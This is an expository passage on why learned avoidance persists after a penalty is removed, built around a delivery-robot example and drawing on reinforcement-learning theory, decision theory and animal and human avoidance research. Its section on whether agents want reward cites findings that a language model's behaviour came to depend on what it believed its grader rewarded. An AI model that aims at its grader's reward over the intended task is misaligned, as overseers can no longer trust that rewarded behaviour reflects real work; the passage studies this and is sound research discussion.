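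They also prove that training may not correct a proxy goal when the levels that expose it are rare. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the proxy and intended goals call for different behavior on only one training level in a thousand. An agent that pursues the proxy goal and fails completely on those levels loses at most 0.001 on average. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, so it can easily stop with an error of that size.

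Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, which is the gap between its return and the best available return. The goals tend to differ in these levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method they tried succeeded when only 1 per cent of the original levels separated the goals, but the methods still failed in some cases where such levels were rarer. In the task with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best available return badly.

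Measuring regret would detect persistent avoidance in the corridor, since the robot earns 5 where it could earn 8. It would not detect an outdated penalty, because as long as the corridor gives −12, the detour is the best route under the current reward and has zero regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the levels that separate the goals, and an outdated penalty breaks that assumption.

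An old goal can persist after training on a new one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 agents to find one coloured shape in a maze and then retrained them, in most cases to find a different one. They compared these with 12 agents trained in only one stage. To measure preferences, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which the agent reached first. Preferences from the first stage survived the second. For instance, an agent trained to find blue diamonds and then red crosses favoured blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only to find red crosses did.

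Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the weights on its features. Training raises the weights on the current goal's features until that goal's value reaches a target. Suppose the target is 2 and training on one feature does not affect the others. The first stage gives blue and diamond a weight of 1 each, and the second gives red and cross a weight of 1 each. A blue diamond is still worth 2 because the second stage did not lower its weights. The full model, in which features can affect one another, correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88 per cent of clear-cut pairs, compared with about 77 per cent for a version based only on the last stage of training.

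The experiment supports the idea of lasting avoidance only by analogy, because these agents learned what to seek and no object carried a penalty. Brown and Young also used one type of network, one training algorithm and a single random seed per agent. Still, their model gives a plausible reason why a penalty's effects might remain after the penalty is deleted. Training changes a preference when it produces an error related to that preference, and a later stage of training may produce no such error.

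### Whether the agent wants the reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and does not automatically become the agent's goal. The essay mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. Turner's argument implies that it is usually a mistake to describe an agent as avoiding a penalty, because this suggests that the penalty is part of what the agent has learned.

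When a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot's network has just been processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens the links among those. Training could strengthen a plan to obtain reward only if such a plan was already influencing the robot's actions. Turner compares this with a robot that always puts rubbish away in a blue room. Few people would expect that robot to end up pursuing blue walls, even though they were present at every reward.

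One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that reliably accompanies it, such as clearing up the rubbish. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things. Some theorems guarantee convergence on the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that their conditions fail in the real world, where an agent cannot safely try everything.

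On this view, the corridor robot may avoid the corridor without representing any penalty. The deductions of 20 might have left only a strong tendency to turn towards the detour at the fork. Unlike the simple robot in the earlier examples, which stores a figure of −12, an agent with only a policy need not store any such figure.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment below the essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever should lead to reward will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task, so training will usually select the reward-seeking policy. He later added that limited exploration could leave an agent pursuing the task rather than reward only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Another researcher, Richard Ngo, replied that an agent may acquire other goals before training is complete.

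An outdated penalty is the kind of mismatch Christiano had in mind. After the repair, an agent that aims at prompt delivery takes the corridor and receives −12, while an agent that aims at reward takes the detour and receives 5. Further training therefore favours the second agent, so a designer who leaves old penalties in place may be reinforcing the aim of getting reward.

Turner's essay leaves open how the argument applies to language models that learn from large amounts of text before any reinforcement learning. Such a model can learn the concept of reward from the text, so it may already do some reward-directed reasoning that training could strengthen. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this can happen in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As reinforcement learning went on, a model's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed its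 grader rewarded.

An online essay, *two notions of a goal*, takes a position between the two. It accepts that agents do not typically learn to pursue reward as such, but treats reward as the measure of success by which they acquire their goals. An agent needs this measure while it is still learning, so that it can weigh a familiar route against the value of trying another. Once its training has ended, it can act on the goals it already has, as the corridor robot can with its exploration turned off.

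The two views lead to different predictions about what happens if the designers delete the penalty and tell the robot. If the robot has only a tendency to avoid the corridor, it will keep taking the detour even after being told, and will change only after it makes trips down the corridor and training acts on the rewards. If the robot pursues reward and can understand what it is told, it should switch to the corridor at once, before it has collected any new reward there. If the designers delete the penalty without telling the robot, its behavior can't show which view is right, because it would keep taking the detour in either case.

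Designers can learn more by telling the robot about the floor and the penalty separately. If they announce that the penalty has been removed while the floor is still wet, a robot that pursues reward will enter the corridor. A robot with a fixed habit will stay out, and so will one that aims at the intended outcome, which is prompt deliveries without accidents. If they instead announce that the floor is dry while the penalty remains, only the robot that aims at the intended outcome will enter. The first trial should take place in a simulator, because on a real wet floor the robot could hurt somebody in the kind of accident the penalty was meant to prevent.

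## Why avoiding a state prevents the agent from learning that it is safe

After the repair and the deletion of the penalty, the corridor gives a reward of 8, but the robot still values it at −12 and takes the detour, which it values at 5. How long this lasts depends on how the robot updates its estimates. A common rule moves an estimate part of the way towards each new reward:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the value estimate for an action, r is the reward the robot just received for taking it, and α, the *step size*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. The rule updates only the estimate for the action the robot took, so taking a detour does not change the corridor's estimate.

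Suppose α = 0.2. The first trip through the dry corridor closes a fifth of the gap between −12 and 8, so the estimate rises by 4 to −8. The second closes a fifth of the remaining 16 and brings it to −4.8. Each visit leaves four-fifths of the error in place, so after n visits the estimate is

Q = 8 − 20(0.8)ⁿ.

This comes to about 4.6 after eight visits and 5.3 after nine. From the ninth visit on, the robot prefers the corridor.

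Nine trips through the corridor are very few for a delivery robot, but with exploration turned off it never makes even one. With a little exploration, it recovers slowly. If it picks a route at random on 2 per cent of trips, it enters the corridor on 1 per cent of all trips and needs about 900 trips to make nine visits, though chance could easily make that 600 or 1,200. In that time it makes about 890 detours, each of which leaves the designers 3 worse off.

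The size of the penalty matters more here than it did on the wet floor, where any deduction above 3 would have kept the robot out. After a penalty of 200 the robot needs 19 visits to recover, and after a penalty of 2,000 it needs 30. A designer who multiplies the penalty by ten for safety adds about ten visits, which take about a thousand trips at this rate of exploration.

How the robot weighs old rewards can matter even more. With α = 1, the estimate equals the last reward, so one dry visit is enough. A robot that averages every reward it has received in the corridor needs 567 dry visits to outweigh 100 wet ones, which would take more than 56,000 trips.

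### Why optimistic errors are short-lived

Now suppose the robot makes the opposite mistake and overvalues the corridor. The corridor has always been dry, and the robot correctly values it at 8. Then the floor gets wet and the designers add the deduction. The robot enters, receives −12, and lowers its estimate to 8 + 0.2(−12 − 8) = 4. That is below the detour's value of 5, so the robot switches to the detour after one bad trip. Its estimate is still much too high, but this does no harm now that the robot avoids the corridor.

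Both errors start at 20 points. The robot discovers the optimistic error at once because it acts on it, but the pessimistic error keeps the robot away from the only place where it could discover the mistake.

Bad luck can have the same effect as a leak. Suppose the corridor is always dry and gives 8 on most trips, but on one trip in twenty a trolley blocks it and the robot gets −12. The corridor is worth 7 on average, which is still better than the detour. But the robot's estimate can never be higher than 8, so the first blocked trip lowers it to 4 or less. Without exploration, the robot then permanently gives up the better route. The chance that it still uses the corridor after 100 trips is less than 1 per cent.

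Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. They suggest that a learner can look cautious because it repeats whatever has worked, whereas people usually attribute caution and resistance to change to the character of a person or organisation, such as a dislike of risk. An observer might well call the robot risk-averse for giving up a variable route in favour of a steady one, although nothing in its program penalises variability.

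The effect is common in simulations. In a standard test with 2,000 randomly generated problems of ten actions each, a learner that always took the action with the highest estimated reward found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, it happened to get low rewards the first few times it tried the best action, and it never chose that action again.

Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this bias appears even if the learner only chooses the apparently worse option less often, without abandoning it. The learner still tries an option more after overestimating its value than after underestimating it, so overestimates are more likely to be corrected. Denrell also shows that most learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, underestimate an option's expected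 value.

### Why a rational agent can settle on the worse option

It would be natural to blame all this on a crude learning rule, but an agent that reasons perfectly can end up in the same position. Suppose the robot can calculate with probabilities and believes there is a chance q that the floor is now dry. One trip would settle the question. If the floor is dry, the robot gains 3 on that trip and on every later one. If it is wet, the robot loses 17 once and goes back to the detour. With a discount factor of γ, a gain of 3 on every trip from now on is worth 3/(1 − γ), so the trip is worth making only if

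3q/(1 − γ) > 17(1 − q).

With γ = 0.99, the long-run gain is 300, and the robot should test the corridor if q is above about 5 per cent. With γ = 0.9, the gain is only 30, and q has to be above 36 per cent. Below the threshold, the detour is the right decision. But the detour provides no evidence about the corridor, so q stays the same and the robot should take the detour again on the next trip. If the floor is dry, the robot keeps losing 3 a trip, even though each decision is right given what it knows.

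Economists have studied this problem in pricing. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* describes the seller's position as often equivalent to a *two-armed bandit*, a problem in which someone chooses repeatedly between two options whose average payoffs are unknown. Rothschild showed that the best policy involves some experimenting but may never reveal the better price. A seller might try the higher price, meet a run of reluctant customers by chance, move to the lower price and stay there, because the expected cost of another experiment is greater than the expected gain.

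The result also applies outside shops. According to Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, whenever trying one option gives no information about the others and future rewards count for less than present ones, a decision-maker who chooses optimally always has some chance of settling on an objectively worse option.

However, the calculation for the robot assumes that the floor doesn't change. If the robot knows that crews repair floors, q should rise with every week since its last visit, and a test eventually becomes worthwhile. Never checking again is therefore rational only if the agent has good reason to think that nothing will change, or if a mistake would be too harmful to risk. Neither reason justifies the simple robot's behavior, because it stores a single number for the corridor and cannot represent how old that number is.

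### When the agent adjusts its policy directly

The policy-gradient methods that Turner discusses change the policy instead of a value estimate. A typical agent of this kind has a numerical *preference* for each action, and the softmax formula turns these preferences into probabilities. Raising one preference makes that action more likely and the others less likely, but no probability reaches zero.

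Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the average update for a single choice. The preference for an action changes by

η × π(action) × (reward for the action − average reward),

where η is the step size. Let π be the probability of taking the dry corridor. The average reward is then 8π + 5(1 − π), and the corridor beats it by 3(1 − π). The push towards the corridor is therefore 3ηπ(1 − π), the payoff difference multiplied by π(1 − π). When the robot tosses a coin, π(1 − π) is 0.25. When it takes the corridor once in a hundred trips, it is about 0.01, so the push is 25 times weaker.

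The updates that favor the corridor get larger as the robot uses the corridor more, so most of the waiting time comes early, when the robot hardly uses it. If η = 0.1 and every update equals its average, the waiting times are roughly as follows.

| Chance of taking the corridor when the penalty ends | Trips until the chance reaches 50 per cent |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 22 |
| 1 per cent | 180 |
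| 0.1 per cent | 1,690 |
| 0.01 per cent | 16,700 |

Once the starting chance is small, dividing it by ten multiplies the wait by about ten. The same formula governs how the robot learned to stay away, except that the payoff difference was 17 on the wet floor instead of 3. A robot that began with a coin toss needed only about 30 wet trips to bring its chance of taking the corridor down to 1 per cent. Returning to a coin toss generally takes between five and six times as long as the training on the wet floor did. The policy-gradient robot therefore gets harder to correct with every further day of that training, whereas the value-learning robot's estimate stops falling at −12 however long the floor stays wet.

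Mei and colleagues prove that an agent updated in this way eventually converges on the best action, but the guaranteed speed drops sharply if that action ever becomes unlikely. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has had during training. If c is 0.1, 1,000 updates guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, but if c is 0.01, the same guarantee takes 100,000 updates.

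That is only an upper limit, but they also give an example of an actual delay. Three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that starts by choosing them with probabilities of 5, 1 and 94 per cent gets close to the best policy in about 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, the agent moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

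In tasks with many steps, the wait can be far longer. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of states in which the preference for the best action at one state keeps falling until the value of another state in the chain passes a threshold.

The policy-gradient robot faces two obstacles, because it rarely visits the corridor and its updates are scaled by the probability of going there. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) isolates the second obstacle by giving the learner feedback on every action, including those it did not take. The learner plays matching pennies, winning a round when it chooses the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. After the switch, the feedback shows that tails would have won, but the learner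 changes slowly because it has almost stopped playing tails. Adding a third action that always loses makes the delay much more harmful. The learner's loss compared with always playing tails then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas an older method called Hedge keeps it constant.

Hennes and colleagues therefore remove the probability from the update. If a robot somehow learned the reward of both routes after every trip and started with a 1 per cent chance of taking the corridor, this change would cut the wait from 180 trips to about 15. But its starting chance would probably be lower. In this simple setting, the altered rule reproduces Hedge, which adds up all the reward each action would have earned, so after a hundred wet trips the corridor's total would be so far behind that it would need 567 dry trips to catch up.

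*Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar problem in a game of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs change every 3,000 rounds. Hedge slowed markedly after the first change and even more after the second. A method that can quickly raise the probability of a rarely used action, if that action now does better than average, adapted fast both times. A robot that receives rewards only for the routes it takes would still have to enter the corridor before any of these methods could help.

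### Stored experience and the missed shortcut

Many agents save their past experience and train on it repeatedly, which lets them learn more from each experience but also keeps old penalties in the training data. Suppose the robot stores its latest 10,000 trips, about 100 of which went through the wet corridor, and trains on random samples of them. Its estimate for the corridor moves towards the average of the stored corridor rewards. After the repair, that average rises above 5 only when at least 85 of the 100 stored corridor trips are new. If the robot uses the corridor once every hundred trips, this takes about 8,500 trips, compared with 900 for a robot that learns from each trip once and discards it.

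If exploration is off, the old corridor trips eventually drop out of the record and no new ones replace them. The robot then has no evidence against the corridor, but also nothing that would change its estimate from −12. Because the deduction was a line in their own program, the designers can do better by recalculating the stored rewards without it. The robot can then learn that the corridor is worth 8 without going there.

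An agent that plans ahead can have the same problem. A program called Dyna-Q learns a model of its surroundings by recording where each move led and what reward followed, and it practises on the model between real moves. In a well-known demonstration, it had to cross a maze with a barrier in the middle, and the best route at first went round the left-hand end. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters opened a shorter route on the right without closing the old one. Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. Its model still had a wall where the gap now was, so extra planning made it less likely to try the right-hand side.

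In a companion test, the experimenters blocked the route the program was using and opened a longer one. The program ran into the new barrier, wandered for a while and found the longer route. A change for the worse interrupts what the agent is doing, but when something improves elsewhere, its usual route still works as before.

Dyna-Q made occasional random moves, but a shortcut usually takes several unfamiliar moves in a row. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making each of five such moves, it will make all five on about one attempt in ten billion.

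A modified program, Dyna-Q+, solved the maze by giving a bonus to moves the agent had not tried recently. If the agent last tried a move τ steps ago, the program adds κ√τ to that move's expected reward, where κ is a small constant. The bonus grows until the agent tries the move again. Because the program applies the bonus during planning, it can choose a route through a series of neglected moves.

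For the corridor robot, with time counted in trips and κ = 1, the bonus has to make up a gap of 17 between −12 and 5, which takes 17² = 289 trips. If the floor is dry by then, one visit gives the planner the new reward of 8. If it is still wet, the visit earns 17 less than the alternative, and the robot will repeat it about every 290 trips for as long as the leak lasts. The wait grows with the square of the gap, so the robot would take 100 times as long to recheck a place where the gap was ten times as large.

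### How an aversion spreads to similar places

So far, the robot has had a separate estimate for each route. Most practical agents instead calculate values from features that many situations share, so what they learn in one situation affects their behaviour in others.

Suppose the building has a second corridor, B, which has never been wet. The robot estimates each corridor's value by adding a weight shared by all corridors to a weight for that corridor alone. Before the leak, every weight is 4, so each corridor is worth 8. The designers then penalise corridor A, which lowers its reward by 20. Training splits this change equally between the shared weight and A's own weight, so both fall to −6. The estimate for A is now correctly −12, but the estimate for B has fallen to −6 + 4 = −2. The robot now avoids B as well, although nobody has ever penalised it there.

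Sharing a weight can also help undo an aversion. If a technician sends the robot through B until it has learned that B is worth 8, the general weight rises from −6 to −1. This raises the estimate for A from −12 to −7 without the robot visiting A. That is still well below 5, and more trips through B will not change it. In a neural network, where most weights affect the estimates for many situations, the estimate for a place can also drift while the agent is training on something else.

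People learn from shared features too. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) uses the term *learning trap* for a false belief that persists despite long experience. *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes Rich and Gureckis's experiments, in which people saw pictures of cartoon bees and decided whether to approach each one. Approaching a friendly bee earned points, and approaching a dangerous one lost points. A bee was dangerous only if it had two particular features, such as two legs and single wings. Many people who saw the result only when they approached settled on a simpler rule, such as avoiding every bee with two legs, and so missed the friendly two-legged bees. Most people who saw the result even when they avoided the bee learned the full rule. Rich and Gureckis tried to prevent the trap by making individual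 bees more distinctive, adding randomness to the results and hiding some features, but none of these changes worked.

In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) simulated a learner that gradually attends more to whichever features seem useful. When the learner received feedback only on the options it approached, it developed a lasting aversion to some of the good ones. It developed no such bias when it received the same amount of feedback on options picked at random. The bias arose because the learner's own choices skewed its sample, not because it had too little information.

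In the accompanying experiment with 101 people, those who saw every result later judged 81.5 per cent of the bees correctly, while those who saw results only when they approached judged 71.5 per cent correctly. The second group also thought that about 36 per cent of the hives were dangerous, when the true figure was 25 per cent. Rich and Gureckis also mention other research suggesting that people may remember an option they avoided as if the bad result they expected had happened. If so, each avoidance would strengthen the belief that led to it. This does not happen to the corridor robot, because avoidance leaves its estimate unchanged.

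Lee and colleagues created a situation most like the repaired corridor when they changed the rule partway through their experiment. After 64 trials, the dangerous bees became friendly and some of the friendly ones became dangerous. One group of 21 people had all adopted a simple rule that made them avoid every bee affected by the change. None of them noticed the change, and 19 were still using their old rule after another 96 trials. Of the people who had learned the full rule from the same limited feedback, 69 per cent noticed the change.

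The researchers then told a new set of participants at the outset that the bees might change their behaviour once. The warning helped those who had learned the full rule, but 93 per cent of those in the trap kept to their simple rule to the end. This suggests that a general reminder to keep an open mind may not be enough. The participants knew that something might change but not where to look, and they would lose three points for a wrong guess and gain only one for a right one.

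Two findings suggest what might help. Lee and colleagues report that in a related task with an unchanging rule, fewer people fell into the trap if they frequently saw how their earnings compared with the best possible score. This comparison shows learners that they are missing something even if they never approach it. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and understood its true structure better, although exploring could also lead to greater losses.

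### An algorithm that only removes actions

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) describes an extreme version of this mechanism, an algorithm called *A-learning* that cannot unlearn avoidance. It starts with a list that pairs every feature the agent can detect with every action it can take. In each state, the agent may take any action that the list still pairs with a feature it detects there. If an action brings an aversive signal, or leads to a state with no permitted actions left, the algorithm deletes the pairs linking that action to every feature the agent detected when it acted. The algorithm never restores a deleted pair, and the agent never tries one as an experiment.

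Ameloot illustrates the reason for making deletions permanent with a task in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 5 for its first 800 uses, −10 for the next 800, and so on in turn. An ordinary value learner with a constant step size keeps revising its estimate of the second action, so it takes losses each time the rewards turn negative again. A-learning deletes that action at the first loss. Ameloot proves that the algorithm never deletes any part of a policy that never leads to an aversive signal. The list of permitted actions is finite and can only get shorter, so it eventually stops changing. From then on, the agent receives no more aversive signals from any starting point where it still has a permitted action.

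These guarantees hold for a task whose dangers do not change. In the corridor example, one deduction would delete the action of entering, and further trips would not restore it after the repair. If the robot detected only that a corridor lay ahead at the fork, the deletion would apply at every corridor entrance in the building. The robot would still be optimal by Ameloot's standard, because the algorithm does not use rewards and an agent is optimal if it avoids aversive signals for ever.

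A second penalty could stop the robot altogether. Ameloot suggests that designers could make a storehouse robot work quickly by sending an aversive signal whenever it exceeds a time limit. Suppose the algorithm has already deleted the corridor from the delivery robot's options, and a crowd on the detour then delays the robot past the limit once. The algorithm deletes the detour too, which leaves no permitted action at the fork. The next time the robot drives from the loading bay to the fork, the algorithm deletes that move as well. The robot then stays in the bay, even though the corridor is dry.

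## Learned aversions in animals and people

Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have studied avoidance that persists after the reason for it is gone, mostly in boxes with electrified floors. In a typical experiment, a light or a buzzer comes on, and the animal gets a shock a few seconds later unless it has jumped to the other side of the box. Dogs and rats soon learn to jump in time. If the experimenter then switches off the shock for good, they may keep jumping at the signal, which prevents them from learning that staying put is now harmless.

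This is *active* avoidance, because the animal prevents the shock by doing something. In *passive* avoidance, it prevents the shock by holding back. For example, rats prefer dark places to bright ones, but a rat that gets a shock on entering a dark compartment often stays in the lit one afterwards. Solomon (1964) reviewed research on punishment and noted that most reviewers emphasised active avoidance and ignored the passive kind. The corridor robot avoids passively, by not turning into the corridor, whereas a dog that does nothing stays where the shock used to come.

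### How the absence of a shock can reinforce anything

A reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, but an animal that successfully avoids a shock seems to receive nothing. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, call this perhaps the most venerable puzzle about how animals learn from unpleasant events. As Krypotos, Effting and colleagues explain in *Avoidance learning* (2015), the behaviourists who once dominated psychology could not accept the obvious answer that a dog jumps to prevent the shock, because it explains the dog's behaviour by an event that has not happened.

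In the 1940s the psychologist Orval Mowrer proposed *two-factor theory* to get around this problem. According to the theory, the animal first learns to fear the signal because a shock follows it. It then learns to jump because jumping reduces its fear, either by taking it away from the signal or by switching the signal off. This relief reinforces the jump, and avoiding the shock is only a by-product.

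If dogs jump a barrier because they fear a shock, they should stop jumping once they are no longer afraid. Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne tested this in 1953 with dogs that had learned to jump at a signal. They turned the shock off permanently but kept presenting the signal. This procedure normally causes *extinction*, the weakening of a learned response when the event that produced it no longer occurs. The dogs kept jumping through 200 trials without a shock.

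Krypotos and colleagues count this against Mowrer's theory, since so many signals without a shock should have removed the fear. That inference is not quite secure, because the dogs always jumped before the moment when the shock used to come. When the experimenters prevented the jump, the fear came back. Other findings are harder to explain with the theory. Rats learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals without a signal, although they may be using the passage of time as one. Animals also learn to avoid shocks when their response doesn't turn off the signal they fear.

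Martin Seligman and James Johnston offered a different explanation in 1973. They assumed that an animal prefers no shock to a shock, and that it learns to expect a shock if it stays and none if it jumps. Every successful jump confirms that jumping is safe but doesn't test whether staying would still bring a shock. The robot's estimate for the corridor goes untested in the same way.

The theory also explains why *response prevention*, or blocking the avoidance response so that the learner has to face the feared situation, works. An animal that cannot jump learns that no shock comes, and it usually jumps less once it is free again. But Seligman and Johnston did not say how expectations and fear are related, so they could not explain why fear returns when the response is blocked. Peter Lovibond later proposed that fear comes from expecting harm. On this view, a dog has little fear while it can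 jump because it expects no shock. When its way is blocked, it expects a shock again and its fear returns.

Expectations explain why the behaviour lasts, but not what reinforces it. The brain may reinforce it by treating an avoided loss as a kind of gain. In *Is avoiding an aversive outcome rewarding?* (2006), Hackjin Kim, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty scanned 16 people as they chose between two actions, to win money on some trials and to avoid losing it on others. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that responds to rewards, rose both after a win and after an avoided loss.

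Neither action was certain to prevent the loss, so people in the scanner had some reason to be pleased each time they escaped it, while a dog on its two-hundredth jump has much less. The experiment is therefore more relevant to how avoidance starts than to why it continues for hundreds of trials after the danger has gone.

### People who keep the chance to avoid

In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (2009), Lovibond and colleagues tested whether being able to avoid a threat keeps people believing in it after it is gone. They taught volunteers that a signal led to a shock and that pressing a button could cancel the shock. They then presented a signal without any more shocks, and only some participants could still press the button. Finally, they took the button away and presented the signal again.

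People who had gone without the button had largely stopped expecting a shock. Those who had kept it still expected one, and their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, showed that they were still anxious. Both groups had repeatedly seen the signal with no shock after it, but people who had pressed the button could attribute the missing shocks to the button, so they had no evidence that the signal itself had become safe.

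Outside the laboratory, people take many precautions that work like the button. Krypotos and colleagues mention travellers who fear a panic attack in the air and will fly as long as they have medication in their pocket. After an uneventful flight, they may still believe that flying without the pills would be dangerous. Psychologists call this a *safety behaviour*, a precaution that someone takes inside the feared situation. The corridor robot has no such precaution, since any trip through the corridor brings it the full reward and corrects its estimate. The number of visits would therefore be a worse guide to what a person has learned than to what the robot has learned.

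In exposure with response prevention, patients gradually enter a feared situation without taking their usual precautions against harm. English guidance recommends it as the first treatment for adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder, according to *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018). The paper uses a reinforcement learning model to examine how the treatment works step by step.

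### The feared seconds that the animal never reaches

The model divides a trial into states by elapsed time. State 1 begins when the light comes on. If the animal stays put, it moves to the next state about every two seconds and reaches State 6 after about ten seconds, when the shock comes. At any point it can jump a barrier to a safe compartment, which takes a little effort.

The animal learns by *temporal-difference learning*, which adjusts the estimated value of each state towards the reward or penalty that follows plus the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the shock is worth −20, a jump is worth −1, and each adjustment closes the whole gap. When an animal that cannot jump gets its first shock, its estimate for State 5 falls to −20. On the next trial, its estimate for State 4 also falls to −20, because State 4 leads to State 5. The drop reaches one state earlier on each trial,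 and gets to State 1 on the fifth. From then on, the light alone frightens the animal.

Suppose that the animal can jump. Jumping takes it from a state worth −20 to safety, and the jump itself is worth −1, so the result is 19 better than the animal expected. A better result than expected can reinforce an action even when the result is only the absence of something bad. This is how reinforcement learning resolves the old puzzle. Jumping as soon as the light comes on also raises the estimated value of State 1 to −1. The animal then has little to fear as long as it keeps jumping, and Moutoussis and colleagues point out that avoidance can continue without much negative emotion.

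The later states keep the values they had, because the animal no longer enters them.

| | State 1, when the light comes on | States 2 to 5, if the animal stays |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks on, jump unavailable | −20 | −20 |
| Animal jumps at once, with shocks on or off | −1 | −20 |
| Shocks off, jump blocked for five trials | 0 | 0 |

Switching off the shock does not change the middle row. To correct the estimates, the experimenter has to block the jump so that the animal stays for all ten seconds. The estimates then improve one state at a time, working backwards from State 5, just as they worsened earlier. On the first blocked trial, however, the animal moves from State 1 into State 2, which it still values at −20, so its estimate for State 1 falls from −1 back to −20. The same arithmetic thus makes a practised avoider calm and makes it afraid again when somebody blocks the jump, as happened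 to the dogs.

In the simulations by Moutoussis and colleagues, forced exposure only had to make the later states look mild enough for the animal to stay in them sometimes. Its own experience then brought the estimates the rest of the way back to zero. Nine forced trips would be enough to start the same process in the corridor robot.

In the rodent experiment behind the model, the animals first received inescapable shocks. The experimenters then made the jump available and switched off the shocks at the same moment, so the animals learned every avoidance response after the danger had ended. Over the next 20 trials, they jumped sooner and sooner. An observer who saw only this stage could easily have concluded that the shocks were still on and that the animals were getting better at dodging them.

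### Why avoidance ought to fade

Those rodents did eventually stop. Now and then an animal jumps late, say in State 3, four seconds after the light. Nothing bad happens, so State 3 looks less dangerous and the animal lingers there more often. It later tries State 4 and then State 5 in the same way. Because jumping takes effort, the animal has a reason to stay once staying no longer looks dangerous. After 270 trials without a shock, the rodents were waiting past the moment when it used to come.

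Solomon's dogs had only 200 trials, and might have stopped too if given more. The comparison is rough because the species and procedures were different, but it is a reason to doubt that avoidance in animals lasts forever if nobody intervenes.

How long avoidance lasts can depend on what kind it is. A dog that is tired or distracted when the buzzer sounds stays where it is, and so gathers evidence by accident about whether the penalty still applies. The robot gathers no such evidence by hesitating at the fork, because it hasn't entered the path it avoids, and with its exploration turned off it never enters that path by accident. Its avoidance can therefore last longer than an animal's, although its mind is much simpler.

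Moutoussis and colleagues also give a general argument that does not depend on the details of the box. Suppose somebody believes with probability p that a situation is safe. If it is dangerous, a visit still passes without harm with probability L. After one harmless visit, Bayes' rule changes the belief that the situation is safe to

p / (p + L(1 − p)).

This is larger than p whenever p lies between 0 and 1 and L is below 1. Suppose a person thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that a situation is safe, and that a dangerous one would be harmless on 80 per cent of visits. One harmless visit raises their estimate that it is safe to about 12 per cent, and ten raise it to about 51 per cent. Even someone who starts at one in a thousand passes 50 per cent after 31 harmless visits. If the person avoids the situation, no harm follows whether it is safe or dangerous, so the belief doesn't change.

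Avoidance can therefore slow the loss of a false belief but cannot strengthen it. While an anxiety disorder is developing, people still sometimes face the situation they fear, and no catastrophe occurs, so their fear should weaken. Yet clinicians see fears that grow in these circumstances and then last for years, and Moutoussis and colleagues conclude that avoidance alone is a poor explanation.

### Why human fears may not fade

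Clinicians have suggested that avoidance persists because people take precautions even when they enter the feared situation, such as carrying pills on a flight. Moutoussis and colleagues reply that people do not take these precautions every time, at least while the habit is forming. This reply is more convincing about growing fears than about established ones. Someone who has carried the same pills on every flight for ten years may never have had a flight without them to learn from.

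The formula allows another explanation, that many human fears concern rare disasters. If a dangerous situation would harm a visitor on only 1 visit in 1,000, a hundred harmless visits raise a person's belief that it is safe from 10 per cent to only about 10.9 per cent. The person is learning correctly, but each harmless visit provides very little evidence. That might explain why a fear barely changes, but not why it grows.

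To explain fears that grow, Moutoussis and colleagues propose that people sometimes count a harmless outcome as a disaster that nearly happened. They take the idea from gambling. In a dice game where only a six wins, a player who rolls a five may think "I nearly won" and take the loss as a sign that a six is coming, although the rolls are independent. Such near misses encourage people to keep gambling, and brain regions that respond to winning money also respond to them.

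Their example of the opposite case is a patient they call Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she feared that people would mock her clothes. If a friend took her to one and she became anxious, she might conclude that she had barely escaped ridicule. The visit would then strengthen the belief that it should have weakened. While anxious, Susie would not consider the possibility that the coffee shop was safe. In the formula, this amounts to treating p as zero, and no number of harmless visits can then raise it.

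This proposal can explain why some people repeatedly go to feared places without becoming less afraid, but it had little direct support when Moutoussis and colleagues made it. They suggest testing it by reversing a gambling experiment, so that people narrowly miss a large loss, and comparing anxious people with others. If the proposal is right, the brain should respond to a narrowly missed loss much as it does to a real one.

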